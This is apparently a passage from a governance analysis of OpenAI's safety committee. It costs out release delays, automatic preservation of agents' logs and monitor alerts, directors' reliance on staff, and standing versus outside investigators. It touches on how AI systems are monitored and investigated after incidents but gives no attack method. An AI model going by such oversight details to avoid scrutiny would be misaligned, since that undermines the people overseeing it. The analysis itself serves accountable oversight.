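Delayed releases could cost far more than the office itself. The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's growth to demand for its latest software. If a new model would raise revenue by 10%, or $1 billion a quarter, each week of delay costs

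$1 billion ÷ 13 ≈ $77 million,

about three times the revised annual budget. Some customers would merely buy later, but others would go to a competitor.

OpenAI's directors must ignore that money when they decide on safety, so a delay counts against a halt only if it harms the mission, for example by letting a less careful company get ahead or by keeping a useful model from people. A committee that halted releases casually would do both kinds of harm. But if a week's delay doesn't harm the mission, even a small chance of preventing a serious incident would justify it.

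Staff might shorten some delays, such as those that followed the committee's requests for more data before a final review. An investigator who attended the earlier tests could ask for the same data three weeks sooner. But investigators who start early see unfinished results and raise more false alarms, each of which takes an engineer away from the tests.

### What people stop writing down

Direct access to records helps only if people keep writing things down. An engineer who knows that investigators read incident tickets may call a colleague instead, and a manager may ask staff to raise doubts in person. Nobody has measured this effect at an AI company, but OpenAI's staff already have reasons to be careful. Korbak and colleagues wrote that after their dismissals "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, who was a director, sent his memo about Altman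 in a self-deleting form.

Machines can keep some records whether or not anyone feels like writing. OpenAI could automatically preserve agents' logs, test results and monitors' alerts, and require whoever closes an incident to enter a short reason. It could also promise not to discipline anyone for recording a doubt that turned out to be wrong. If this took each of its roughly 200 safety staff 15 minutes a day, the annual cost would be

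200 × 0.25 × 240 = 12,000 hours,

or a little over six full-time jobs. At $1.3 million each, that is about $8 million a year, more than the budget for counsel and technical experts combined. OpenAI would also create more documents for opponents in a lawsuit to demand.

Even this would not capture the engineer's hunch that something is wrong with the test environment, so investigators would still need to talk to people and have their trust.

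### Judgment on loan from the staff

Directors with capable staff can stop thinking for themselves without noticing. The staff recommend a decision in a paper, and the directors approve it after a short meeting. Delaware law generally protects directors who rely in good faith on experts chosen with reasonable care, which makes it easier to defer.

Outside advisers can have the same effect. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, witnesses accused OpenAI's 2023 board of following bad legal advice when it dismissed Altman. Experts quoted in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was the more likely cause. Either way, the directors had to answer for the decision. A lawyer can tell directors whether they are allowed to dismiss a chief executive but can't tell them whether the company will fall apart as a result.

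The SSC could ask its staff to set out the evidence and the choices without recommending one, and have each member write down a view before the discussion. If this took each member three hours per decision, 12 major decisions a year would take the five members 180 hours, about 14% of their time if they worked the average hours of a company director. The SSC could also lose useful advice, since an investigator who has spent a month on a problem may well know best what to do about it. Members could ask for the investigator's opinion after recording their own.

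### Comparing the three arrangements

| | Standing staff | Advisers on call | Borrowed employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | About $13 million a year for 15 people at the higher pay estimate | About $5 million for a three-month review, and $20 million or more for a large investigation | No fee at OpenAI, but other projects lose the employees' time |
| Speed | Can start the same day | Days or weeks to hire and vet, unless the committee has arranged this beforehand | Can start the same day if management cooperates |
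| Depth of access | Broad, and continues between incidents | Usually limited to one assignment | Best knowledge of particular systems, but little view of other teams |
| Independence | High if the committee controls pay and dismissal | Depends on who chose them and whether they want more work from the company | Low, because they return to the managers they have examined |

Standing staff are expensive if they have little to do. An investigator paid $1.3 million a year costs as much as about 1,100 hours from an adviser at $1,200 an hour. If the committee needs less than seven months of full-time work a year, it would save money by hiring the adviser. It will usually need less than that from lawyers, who are mainly useful in disputes. It will probably need at least that much from people who read logs, given how many incidents OpenAI had in 2026.

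Borrowed employees cost money too, though they look cheapest because nobody sends a bill. In the invented case of the 3 test runs, the overseers requested 120 hours of engineers' time. At $1.3 million a year per engineer, that time is worth about $81,000, whether the engineers work for the committee or for the company. Borrowing them would save the committee only the cost of employing people during quiet weeks. It would also give the committee access to the engineer who built the test environment, whom it could not replace however large its budget.

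Outside experts can also work quickly once they have access. Wijk and colleagues needed only six days on OpenAI's premises, but they published their report on 26 August, more than six weeks after the last events it covered. Although that is fast for an investigation of a past attack, it would be far too slow for a release nine days away. To make good use of those nine days, the committee would need at least one investigator of its own who already had a login and knew which engineer to ask.
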